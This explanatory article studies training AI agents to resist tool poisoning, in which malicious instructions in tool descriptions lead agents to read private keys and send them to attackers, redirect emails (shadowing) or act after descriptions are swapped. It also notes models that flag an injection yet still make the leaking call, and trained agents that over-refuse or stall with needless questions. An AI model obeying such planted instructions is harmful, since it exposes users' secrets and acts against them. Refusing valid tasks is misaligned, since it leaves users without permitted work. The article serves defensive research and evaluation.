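# Does training against tool poisoning carry over to attack styles the model has not seen?

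## What tool poisoning is and what resistance training should teach

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are language models connected to software that can act for a user. The attacker adds instructions to a tool's description to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Developers can respond with resistance training, which means fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples) to keep to the user's task when other text contains conflicting instructions. Those examples cover only some of the ways to write a malicious instruction. An attacker can reword it, translate it or delay its effect until a trigger occurs, so the value of the training depends on how far it carries over to styles the model has not seen.

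### One request through an agent

A language model produces text and cannot open a file itself. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the surrounding system executes the calls the model writes and can feed the results back to it.

A tool's provider is whoever publishes it. For a tool called `read_file`, the provider supplies a name, a tool description (roughly, "returns the contents of a text file") and an argument schema (a machine-readable list of inputs, here just a string called `path`). Together these are the tool metadata. The application copies the metadata into the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything.

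The user now asks for a summary of `notes/meeting.txt`. The model compares the request with the available tools, selects `read_file`, and writes a call with `path` set to `notes/meeting.txt`. The application runs the call and adds the file's contents, called the tool output, to the context. The model reads the output and writes the summary, or makes another call if it needs one.

Suppose an attacker has added a sentence to the description that directs the model to fill in the path to the user's login keys instead. The request and the tool are the same, and the call is still well formed because the schema accepts any string. But the agent opens the wrong file, and the keys are now in the context, where a later call could send them elsewhere. The poisoned description is already in the context when the model makes its first choice, whereas an attack hidden in a web page or an email reaches the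 model as tool output, after a call.

### The protocol that carries the descriptions

Research on tool poisoning has developed around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, *MCP-38*, 2026). Its main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host, such as a coding assistant, runs one client for each server it connects to, and each server is a program that offers tools. Under the current specification, the client asks the server for a list of tools, the server returns their metadata, the model selects one, and the client passes the call to the server and the result back to the model (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The standard covers only this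 exchange, and Model Context Protocol's architecture guide leaves each application to manage the text it receives.

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning on 1 April 2025. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) defines it as malicious instructions inside MCP tool descriptions that are "invisible to users but visible to AI models". The researchers tested it on Cursor, a coding assistant, with a tool presented as a way to add two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read private keys and a configuration file and send them in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the stolen key.

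The same notice described two variants. In shadowing, an attacker writes one tool's description to change how the agent uses a different tool. In their test, Cursor sent emails to the attacker although the user had named another recipient. In what security writers call a rug pull, the provider swaps an approved description for a poisoned one.

### Why the burden falls on the model

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) advises implementers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this.

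Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined whether agent frameworks, the libraries between the protocol and the model, enforce protections against tool poisoning. They ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models through 12 frameworks, read the frameworks' code, and found no intentional defence in any of them. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate across nine core frameworks, 23 to 26%, but the rate across models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Two frameworks did better by accident. For example, Pydantic AI blocked some attacks because it rejects duplicate tool names.

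So the model matters far more than the framework, at least among the configurations tested. But because the comparison is between finished models, it cannot show which part of a model's training made it resistant, or whether the model would resist a new kind of attack.

### Why "ignore all instructions in descriptions" is the wrong lesson

Legitimate tool descriptions are full of instructions, so a rule against following any instruction in a description would damage the agent as well as stop the `read_file` attack. The model never sees the code behind a tool, so it has to work out from the metadata when the tool applies and how to call it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that developers write "use this when" guidance, which is in effect an instruction to the model. The MCP specification also suggests that a shop's server include in a description how long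 a shopping basket lasts, so that the model can take it into account.

Models use tool descriptions when choosing between tools. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models a choice between tools that did the same job and differed in one piece of metadata. They compared brief descriptions with ones that also explained the parameters or the return values. Of 30 estimates, one for each pairing of model and task, 21 showed a clear preference for the fuller description and none for the brief one. The study measured which tool a model picks, not whether it finishes the job, so it doesn't show how much a model would lose by ignoring descriptions, though it makes a small loss seem unlikely.

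The training should instead teach source discipline, which means deciding whether to follow an instruction based on who supplied it and what that source has the authority to decide, regardless of the wording. In a tool description, the provider may explain its own tool, including when to use it and what form the arguments take, but may not override the user or control other tools.

In the `read_file` example, a provider may require paths relative to the project folder, and the model should then rewrite the user's path in that form. But the provider is not entitled to replace the user's file with another. These two instructions can look alike, since both concern the same argument and both can be polite imperatives. They differ because the provider knows what form of path its code accepts, while only the user can say which file to read.

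Source discipline is harder to apply when tools depend on each other. In the specification's shopping example, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must pass to later calls. If a later tool's description requires the model to create a basket first, it refers to another tool, but only to state a condition for its own use. The model can't accept every such condition, because Invariant Labs' adding tool presented the theft of the keys as one. It also has to check whether the user's task could plausibly need the step, and adding two numbers never needs a private key. Source discipline therefore requires judgement about the task, which a rule about how descriptions are worded can't replace.

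OpenAI applies a similar idea in its "chain of command", which gives every instruction a level of authority based on its source. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, gives the order as platform, developer, user and then guidelines, with untrusted data ignored by default. Tool descriptions fit poorly into this order. A model cannot ignore them as it would untrusted data, but they do not have the developer's authority either, although applications may load them into the system prompt alongside the developer's own instructions. Shen and colleagues argue that models treat text in these fields as system-level instructions. A model that infers authority from where text appears will give the tool's provider too much of it.

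### Two ways to train, and what they leave open

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model an input and a good response, and adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable. For resistance training, the input could be the request for `notes/meeting.txt` with the poisoned description in context, and the response could be a tool call with the path the user wanted. This gives the model an example of the right behaviour but no explicit example of the wrong one.

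Preference optimisation supplies both. The version that matters here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses triples: an input $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the example, $y_w$ is the call with the user's path and $y_l$ the call with the attacker's. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

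where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ by a wider margin than the reference does. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off after a smaller shift, which keeps the model closer to where it began.

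*Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) reports a worked example on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. The first stage pairs ordinary requests with poisoned tool descriptions. To prevent over-refusal, where a model avoids attacks by also declining valid requests, the second stage adds clean descriptions. For these, the preferred response is the correct call and the rejected one is empty or invalid.

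Neither method gives the model a reason for preferring one call to another. A training pair records only which call is better, and many rules would produce the same choice. If every poisoned description in the training set uses capital letters and mentions credentials, the model might learn source discipline, or it might learn to disregard anything in capitals. Capital letters would then be a surface pattern, meaning a feature of wording, position or format that is common in the training attacks but does not itself make an instruction illegitimate. Both rules produce the same behaviour on the training attacks, so scores on those attacks can't show which one the model learned.

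A model trained to resist tool poisoning might learn surface patterns, or it might learn source discipline, which means judging an instruction by who wrote it and what it tries to control. Testing on a held-out family, a group of attacks that share a defining feature and were absent from training, can help distinguish the two. If the model learned surface patterns, an unseen style without those patterns should succeed about as often as it did before training. The model should also handle honest descriptions worse. For example, it may ignore a required date format because the provider wrote the requirement in capitals. If the model learned source discipline, the unseen style should fail, provided the model understands the instruction at all, because the author and what the author is trying to control are the same as before. The model should also follow the honest provider's date format. A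 real model may well land in between. It might learn that descriptions should never name a file, which is broader than any wording but still isn't a judgement about authority.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious text patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. A fine-tuned model could learn much subtler patterns, so it might catch attacks that the scanner missed. Shaikh and Montaruli also found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the poisoned text as a prompt injection but still made the call that leaked the data. A test therefore has to score the agent's actions rather than its comments.

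### Attack success rate and benign utility

Most of the scoring uses two metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of attack-free tasks that the agent completes correctly.

Suppose a tester prepares 200 attacked runs in familiar styles, 200 in an unseen style, and 200 ordinary tasks. Before training, the attacker succeeds in 80 runs of each attacked set, an ASR of 40%, and the agent completes 180 ordinary tasks, a benign utility of 90%. After training, the familiar attacks succeed only 4 times (2%). If the unseen style still succeeds 76 times (38%), the model has probably learned surface patterns. If it succeeds 6 times (3%), the result fits source discipline, although the new style may also happen to share a pattern with the old ones. A model that ignored every description might bring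 both attack rates to zero but complete only 110 ordinary tasks, reducing its benign utility to 55%. If the unseen style had succeeded only 6 times before training, the 3% afterwards would not be evidence that the training carried over.

Published attack success rates (ASRs) need careful reading because researchers define success differently. Of the 2,113 successes Shaikh and Montaruli recorded, 64.9% were cases where the agent issued the attacker's tool call. In another 23.0% they confirmed contact with the attacker's server, and in only 12.1% they verified that a secret had arrived. Researchers also use different denominators. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tool poisoning, divides successes by valid outputs alone, which excludes runs where the model produces a malformed response. If resistance training makes a model produce malformed calls more often, an ASR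 computed that way will not show the damage, and the tester has to look for it in benign utility.

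## Deciding which attack styles count as unseen

Almost any test attack is new in some respect, so a tester has to decide which differences matter before measuring whether resistance carries over. Suppose a model is trained on poisoned `read_file` descriptions and is then tested on one that names a different file. A model that had memorised the sentence around the filename would still resist this attack, but the memorised sentence would not help if the attacker translated it into Finnish.

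### Seven ways for an attack to be new

In the table below, the training attack is a `read_file` description that contains a plain-English instruction for the agent to open the user's login keys. Each row changes one thing about this attack.

| What is new | Example of a test attack | What a model could still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The same generator writes another such order, naming a different key file | Almost everything |
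| Wording | A polite usage note asks for the same file | The request for keys and its position |
| Encoding or language | The order is in Finnish, or in an encoding such as Base64 | The position, and the goal if the model can decode the text |
| Trigger condition | The order applies only when the user mentions an invoice | The order itself |
| Target tool | The description redirects the email tool instead (shadowing) | The commanding tone |
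| Attacker goal | The order is to delete a file | The tone and position |
| Place in the context | The order sits in the argument schema, or in a new description sent after approval | The wording and the goal |

An attack can be new on one or more of these axes, and researchers use "unseen" and "out-of-distribution" for very different combinations. *LocalAlign* (2026) describes a fine-tuning defence against prompt injection, the wider class of attack that includes tool poisoning. It trains on two datasets and reports out-of-distribution results on six others. But the new datasets mainly change the user's task and setting, and the simple attacks come from one list of five types, so the results provide little evidence about new attack styles.

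*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested its detector on attack families left out of training, and the detector caught 99.98% of those attacks with no false alarms. However, the four families correspond to four sources of attacks, and all of them try to make a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The test therefore covers only new methods of pursuing the same goal.

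### What a random split measures

The usual way to make a test set is to shuffle one dataset and set aside a fifth of it. This guarantees only that the test examples are new. MCPTox, the tool-poisoning benchmark, has 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 servers and 353 tools, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). That is about 30 cases per server and four per tool.

Suppose a developer trained on a random 80% of those cases and tested on the rest. If every tool had four cases, the chance that a test case's other three were also in the test set would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, so over 99% of the test attacks would involve a tool that also appeared in a training attack. Practically all of them would involve a server seen in training. Any wording style or attacker goal with more than a handful of cases would also appear in both sets.

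*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this kind of split inflates a defence's measured performance. It studied classifiers that label text as malicious or harmless, not agents trained to resist attacks, so its figures are not attack success rates, but both kinds of experiment have the same splitting problem. Fomin ran 18 datasets, with 105,034 samples in all, through a language model and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations.

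The main metric was AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin shuffled the samples into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912.

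That drop means the classifier went from misordering about one pair in 250 to one in 11. Three other models had gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The gap varied much more across individual datasets. On the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when training included other samples from the same source and 69.1% when it did not. On the safeguard dataset, the difference was only 1.2 points.

Part of the trouble may be that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts without judging their content, and a separate classifier named the right dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap, though. Removing 14 features that behaved like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and a 12.5-point gap remained among five datasets that mix both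 kinds of prompt. Resistance training runs a similar risk if the clean descriptions come from real servers while a language model writes all the poisoned ones.

Holding out a dataset is also different from holding out an attack family, since another dataset may contain the same kind of attack. Fomin tested this by holding out whole categories instead of single datasets. Accuracy on direct requests for harmful content fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category are very similar and holding out only one had left the other in training. For instructions hidden in emails, documents and tool responses, accuracy barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%, so the related datasets had apparently contributed almost nothing.

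The reverse mistake is to hold out attack types but draw the training and test examples from the same datasets. Fomin points out that the evaluation of TaskTracker, an earlier detector, had this flaw. A test of a new style has to hold out both the attack type and the dataset.

### Holding out a whole family

The tester first labels every attack on all seven axes and records its server, its tool and the model that wrote it. Names from published papers are a poor substitute for these labels. Shen and colleagues found that researchers use overlapping or inconsistent terms for similar attacks, such as "name collision" and "shadowing". A tester who relied on those names could train on an attack and then count the same attack as unseen because it had another name.

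Shen and colleagues built their list of threats by merging two candidates if they had the same root cause and attack surface, and splitting them if they worked differently or needed different mitigations. For a held-out test, the mechanism matters more than the mitigation. Two attacks belong in one family if a feature learned from one would be enough to catch the other.

The tester then removes every example of one family from training. The tester also must not use that family in any other decision that shapes the model, such as when to stop training or which version to keep. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies this rule to a detector's alarm threshold, which the researchers set using only harmless prompts and the remaining families. If they had also used the held-out family, the threshold would have been partly fitted to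 attacks that were supposed to be new.

The training and test sets should also use different tools, servers, attacker goals and attack-generating models. Otherwise the held-out family can share an incidental feature with the training families, and a model can pass the test by recognizing that feature.

*BASIS* (2026) shows how easily this could happen. It detects prompt injections with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal attention values. The researchers wrote six types of attack, and the probe had a perfect AUC on all four tasks they tried, with each of six language models. But they ended every attack with the same sentence about the format of the answer, and drew every attacker goal from one list of 98 phrases. The list mixed hostile and innocent phrases so that a keyword filter couldn't succeed, but the attacks still shared the final sentence. If the clean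 examples lacked that sentence, a probe that had learned to detect only that would also have scored perfectly, and holding out one of the six attack types would not have revealed that the probe had done so.

It is harder to notice when the training and test attacks come from the same model. *RAISED* (2026), a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, uses one frozen model to write the tasks, solve them and write the attacks. Models tend to reuse their own phrasing, so if this one also wrote the test attacks, the trained agent might recognise that phrasing in every attack family. Having a different model, or people, write the test attacks fixes this.

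If the held-out family appears only on new servers, with new goals and a new author, the tester can't tell which change made the agent fail. So the tester should also run the familiar families under the new conditions. If familiar attacks succeed 3% of the time on the new servers and held-out attacks succeed 35% of the time, the family is the likely cause. If both succeed 35% of the time, the training probably didn't carry over even to new servers, and the test has shown little about style.

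Some axes can't be fully separated. For example, a shadowing attack needs a second tool, so a model that has never seen shadowing has also never seen a description aimed at another tool. The tester can only record such overlaps and avoid crediting the result to a single axis.

Finally, the tester repeats the procedure, holding out each family in turn. This is quick for Fomin's classifiers, which train in minutes, but Fomin warns that it could be impractical where each round needs compute-intensive fine-tuning. With five families, the tester would have to fine-tune five models.

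### Reading a transfer matrix

Holding out one attack family at a time shows how well a model trained on all the others handles the one it has not seen. A transfer matrix gives more detail, because the tester trains a separate model on each family and tests every model on all the families. Training on one poisoning style and testing on several others fills in a single row of that matrix.

The matrix below uses invented numbers. Each cell is an ASR in percent, and the last column is the average ASR across the four families the model was not trained on.

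| Trained on | Direct orders | Encoded text | Conditional | Shadowing | Changed after approval | Mean of unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 50 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 46 |
| Direct orders | **2** | 38 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Encoded text | 10 | **3** | 14 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Conditional | 9 | 39 | **3** | 15 | 9 | 18 |
| Shadowing | 11 | 37 | 16 | **2** | 12 | 19 |
| Changed after approval | 5 | 38 | 12 | 13 | **3** | 17 |

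Across the 20 cells outside the diagonal, training cuts the average success rate of unseen attacks from 46% to 16%. That average is misleading for anyone facing encoded attacks. Unless the training includes encoded text, those attacks still succeed 38% of the time on average, compared with 40% before training. The overall average is much lower because the other four families average 11%.

The models trained on direct orders and on encoded text have the same mean, 14%, but the one trained on encoded text has some resistance to every style, with a worst case of 20%, while the one trained on direct orders has almost no added protection against encoded text. The worst case matters more than the mean because an attacker can choose the style that works. *LocalAlign* likewise reports the highest ASR among the five types for its simple attacks.

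The untrained row makes cells comparable. If $A_{0j}$ is the untrained ASR on family $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the ASR on that family after training on family $i$, then the share of successful attacks that training removed is

$$T_{ij} = 1 - \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{0j}}$$

A value of 1 means training stopped every successful attack, 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative value means it made the model more vulnerable. Training on direct orders gives 0.87 for conditional attacks and 0.05 for encoded ones. The measure is unreliable when the untrained model's ASR is close to zero. Each cell also needs enough runs for a useful confidence interval, since in 100 runs the difference between 40% and 38% is only two successful attacks.

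The encoded column suggests that a model trained on the other four families would also fail on encoded text. This isn't certain, because a model might learn something from a mixture of families that it wouldn't learn from any single one. A developer who plans to train on the mixture therefore still needs to do the run that holds out encoded text.

Negative values occur in practice. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, built a real matrix for problems other than tool poisoning. They trained Gemma-3-27B on one problem at a time to behave the same way with and without a misleading context. They then tested it on sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken view), jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), frustration after repeated rejection, and prefill attacks, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

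Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%, a $T$ of −0.78. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training against jailbreaks lowered the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81 on a ten-point scale, but the jailbreak success rate went from 49% to 51%. Readers need the untrained model's results to see that this training reduced frustration but, on this test, made no progress against jailbreaks.

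Gautam and colleagues used two training methods across the rows, so the rows differ in training method as well as in problem. They also used only one base model. Reversals this large may also be less likely in tool poisoning, because every attack family needs the same correction, which is to keep to the user's task.

### What the base model already knew

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small language model, to detect known prompt injections. It reached an F1 score of 0.985, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. They report that performance dropped significantly on new injection styles, but don't say by how much. They also leave out the untrained baseline, so readers can't tell whether training helped on the new styles.

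They do give error rates for a different detector, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters. It missed 59% of the attacks in an existing dataset before fine-tuning and none after. When the researchers changed the content of the attacks but kept the same task structure, the fine-tuned detector missed 85 out of 100.

The perfect score did not carry over to the altered attacks. But it's hard to know whether the fine-tuning helped against them, because Wang, Zhang and Gu never ran the original detector on them. If that detector would have missed 95, the fine-tuning helped a little, but if it would have missed 60, the fine-tuning did harm.

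DataSentinel, another fine-tuned detector, shows the same gap in a larger comparison from the same paper. It missed no attacks on its own benchmark but 66.7% of those on the new one that Wang, Zhang and Gu had built. They were promoting a rival detector, so they had some interest in a benchmark that older defences would fail. Still, *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, also reports that defences that work on particular benchmarks often fail on others.

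When the defence is a trained agent, the untrained baseline also matters because the experimenter controls the fine-tuning but usually not the earlier training. The base model may have learned from public text about tool poisoning, and its developer may already have trained it to resist such attacks. Invariant Labs published its examples in April 2025 and MCPTox appeared later that year, so a model released in 2026 could have had both in its training data. The experimenter can therefore claim only that a "held-out" attack style was absent from the fine-tuning.

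The tester has to run the same attacks on the model as it was before this training, with the same tools, settings and scoring. If the attack success rate (ASR) was already low then, a low ASR after training is no evidence of transfer, even if the attack family was new to the training set.

A high ASR before training doesn't show that an attack style is unseen either. A base model may already recognise encoded attacks but fail to act on that recognition, as when Claude Sonnet 5 identified an injection but made the harmful call anyway. Training on direct orders might teach the model to refuse the attacks it recognises, and its ASR on encoded attacks could fall from 40% to 3% even though the training data contained nothing about encoding. The developer of that model gets the full benefit, but the same training might do much less for a base model that had never learned to recognise encoded attacks.

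No experimenter can rule out that the base model has already seen an attack style without knowing everything in its training data. Repeating the experiment on a different base model helps, as does writing some of the test attacks after the base model's training cutoff. The tester can also fine-tune another copy of the model on the same number of ordinary, attack-free tool calls. If the attack success rate on the held-out family falls just as far in that copy, the attacks in the resistance training did not cause the drop.

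## Choosing training data and an objective that can transfer

A held-out test shows what a model learned. The developer influences that earlier, by choosing the training examples and the objective, which is the score that training tries to improve. Both choices affect which shortcuts, such as relying on surface patterns, earn the model a good score.

In the `notes/meeting.txt` example, the developer could reward the model for refusing, for choosing the user's file over the attacker's, or for doing whatever it would have done without the attacker's text. Any of these rewards could stop the attack, but each could let the model learn different shortcuts.

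### Rewarding refusal

In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) used DPO to teach models to refuse harmful requests that look benign. These requests have a casual tone and lack the alarming words that usually trigger a refusal. One is a friendly request to look through a server's logs for hints about credentials.

Halloran started from a public catalogue of 291,161 software vulnerabilities and narrowed it to about 34,000 of the relevant kinds. He then used GPT-4o to pick out 1,150 exploits that an agent could carry out with one MCP server for reading and editing files, and to rewrite each as a request. The resulting dataset, MCP-FBAs, has 1,035 attacks and 1,035 harmless requests for training, and 115 attacks and 171 harmless requests for testing.

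For each attack, the preferred response was a fixed refusal message and the rejected response was the commands that carried out the attack. For each harmless request, the preferred response used the right tool and the rejected response used the opposite tool, such as one that writes a file instead of reading it.

Halloran sampled ten answers to every test attack and counted a strict refusal only if the model refused all ten times. DPO raised the strict refusal rate of the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.8% to about 34%. Halloran reports an average relative improvement of 87% across all models, but the paper's absolute averages are inconsistent with its individual scores. The reported average after DPO is 6.7% for eight models, but two of them scored 34% and 23.9%, which would put the average above 7% even if the other six never refused. After training, the models still accepted nearly all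 the harmless requests.

The test attacks came from the same catalogue, server and GPT-4o pipeline as the training attacks, so only the individual examples were new. Even so, the best model complied at least once in ten tries with about two-thirds of them. When Halloran instead put relevant training examples into the prompt at run time, without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B strictly refused 73.4% of the attacks. The examples evidently contained information that the model had not learned from DPO.

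This dataset also has an easy shortcut, because GPT-4o wrote the attacks and Claude drafted the harmless requests. A model could lower its loss by learning to tell the two writing styles apart. The low refusal rates suggest that these models didn't learn even this shortcut very well, but a stronger model might.

This target has a bigger problem for tool poisoning. Halloran's attacks arrive as user requests, so the model has to judge whether a request is harmful, not whether its source has the authority to make it. Refusal is also the wrong response when an honest user asks for a summary and someone else has poisoned a tool description. Refusing the whole task keeps the attacker from stealing the keys but still lets them stop the agent from working.

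### Rewarding the user's task over the attacker's

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models to carry on with the user's task. Their method, SecAlign++, starts from a general dataset in which each entry has an instruction and sometimes data to apply it to, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They insert an instruction from another entry into the data. The preferred response is the model's own answer to the original request without the insertion, and the rejected response is its own answer to the inserted instruction alone. They then use DPO to train the model to favour the preferred response when it reads the original request with the altered data.

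The results of training depend on which model writes these answers. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that hide attacks in tool outputs. Before training, attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time on AgentDojo and 53.8% on InjecAgent. Training on the model's own answers reduced these rates to 1.9% and 0.5%, but training on answers from GPT-5 reduced them only to 7.7% and 28.5%. After training on answers from an older model, text-davinci-003, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but benign utility fell from 59.8% to 15.5%. Chen and colleagues argue that when another model writes the answers, the trained model partly learns to imitate that model's style instead of resisting attacks.

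The training examples contained no tool calls, so what the model learned carried over from ordinary text to agents. This is good evidence of transfer to a new setting, but weaker evidence of transfer to new attack styles. About 90% of the training attacks were plain inserted instructions, and the rest put a fake answer before the instruction.

A model could satisfy this objective by ignoring anything in a tool output that reads like an instruction. It could also use a narrower rule. Models trained with an earlier version of the recipe learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, because the injections in training always came last.

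The DPO loss has another weakness, which the *RAISED* team set out mathematically. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, meaning the directions in which the weights would move to make each response more likely. A small DPO update moves the weights by $\alpha(g_w - g_l)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive step size. The effect on the preferred response is approximately

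$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx \alpha\left(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w^{\top} g_l\right)$$

If the two gradients overlap enough, the right-hand side is negative and the preferred response becomes less likely. The loss can still fall, because it depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 20% to 15% and that of the rejected response falls from 10% to 1%. The ratio rises from 2 to 15, but the probability of any other response also rises, from 70% to 84%. For example, the agent might stop to ask the user a needless question, and the loss would not penalise it.

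### Rewarding the model's own clean behaviour

The *RAISED* team trained the model to respond as it would have if the attack had not been there. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads a clean run and records the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). A trainable copy, the student, reads the same run, sometimes clean and sometimes with an injection added to a tool output. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by lowering the loss

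$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i \in I} D_{\text{KL}}\left(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\right)$$

This is the loss for one run, and training lowers its average over all the runs. Here $\theta$ is the student's weights, and $I$ is the set of positions of the tokens that the model wrote, so the student doesn't learn to imitate tool outputs. At position $i$, $q_i$ is the teacher's distribution over next tokens and $p_\theta$ is the student's. $h_i$ is the clean text before that position, $\tilde{h}_i$ is the same text with the injection, and $h'_i$ is whichever version the student receives. The team used the injected version about half the time.

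The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The sum runs over every next token $v$, and the result is zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose the clean teacher gives a 90% probability to the token that begins the user's file path, and the student gives it only 30% after reading an injection. If we group all other tokens together, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.7)$, or about 0.79. Training lowers the divergence by moving the student's probability back towards 90%. To save storage, the team kept the teacher's 256 most likely tokens at each position and grouped the rest together.

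This loss covers the whole distribution, so the student can't shift probability to some third behaviour without a penalty. *RAISED* trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 runs with each objective. On 500 ordinary questions, the average divergence from the original model was 0.001 with this loss, 0.029 with DPO and 0.044 with supervised fine-tuning. The paper doesn't claim to show that this drift reduces ability.

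The choice of training runs also matters. The frozen model writes a small simulated environment with three to six working tools, a user request, and a program that checks whether the agent has fulfilled the request. In a separate call, the same model attempts the task, typically using three to eight tool calls. The team keeps only successful runs. In another call, the model writes an injection and chooses where to place it within a tool output. It sees that output and the attacker's goal but not the user's request. The team collected 10,000 runs for each model it trained.

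Many of the tasks require the agent to act on legitimate guidance from a tool. For example, an error message may name the corrected record to use, or an action that looks finished may need another step. In some scenarios, a tool output reveals a necessary step that the user never mentioned, and for 30% of these the team asked for wording that resembles an injection. A student that ignores everything that sounds like an order will fail to match the teacher on these runs, so the loss directly penalises that shortcut.

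The team included such tasks because it had found that other forms of resistance training left agents reluctant to act on tool outputs. One trained model asked the user for a verification code that it could have retrieved with its own tools. In seven attack-free examples on Gemma, *RAISED* completed all seven tasks, SecAlign++ completed three and supervised fine-tuning completed none. But the team chose examples that the original model completed and at least one defence did not, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

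The student can still learn shortcuts under this objective. It might learn the phrasing of the one model that writes every attack, as already mentioned. Because that model can't see the user's request, the student might also learn to ignore instructions that seem unrelated to the task. An attack disguised as a necessary step could then succeed. The student also inherits the teacher's mistakes, since the loss rewards whatever the teacher did on the clean run.

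### Separating the data from the objective

SecAlign++ and *RAISED* differ in both data and objective, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. *RAISED* therefore includes a further experiment with Glaive, an existing dataset of tool calls, using instructions copied from other Glaive examples as the injections.

The table shows results for Gemma-4-12B in percent. Results for the trained models are averages over three training runs. The last row is the full *RAISED* method. AgentDyn is a benchmark with longer tasks, in which outside text can contain instructions that the agent should follow.

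| Training data | Objective | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| General instructions | DPO (SecAlign++) | 77.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1 | 1.8 | 48.6 | 2.3 |
| Glaive | Match clean behaviour | 80.1 | 1.1 | 55.5 | 2.1 |
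| Self-generated | DPO | 82.2 | 1.0 | 55.6 | 1.6 |
| Self-generated | Match clean behaviour | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

Every trained model has an attack success rate below 2.5% on both benchmarks, so we can't use these attacks to determine which objective gives the strongest resistance. The models differ mostly in benign utility. Supervised fine-tuning gives the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the resulting agent completes only 17.5% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks.

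With Glaive data, training to match clean behaviour preserves about 7 points more utility on AgentDyn than DPO does. With self-generated data, the gap is 4.4 points, not much larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.4). Changing the data helps at least as much as changing the objective. Under DPO, switching from Glaive to self-generated data adds 3.1 points of utility on AgentDojo and 7.0 on AgentDyn.

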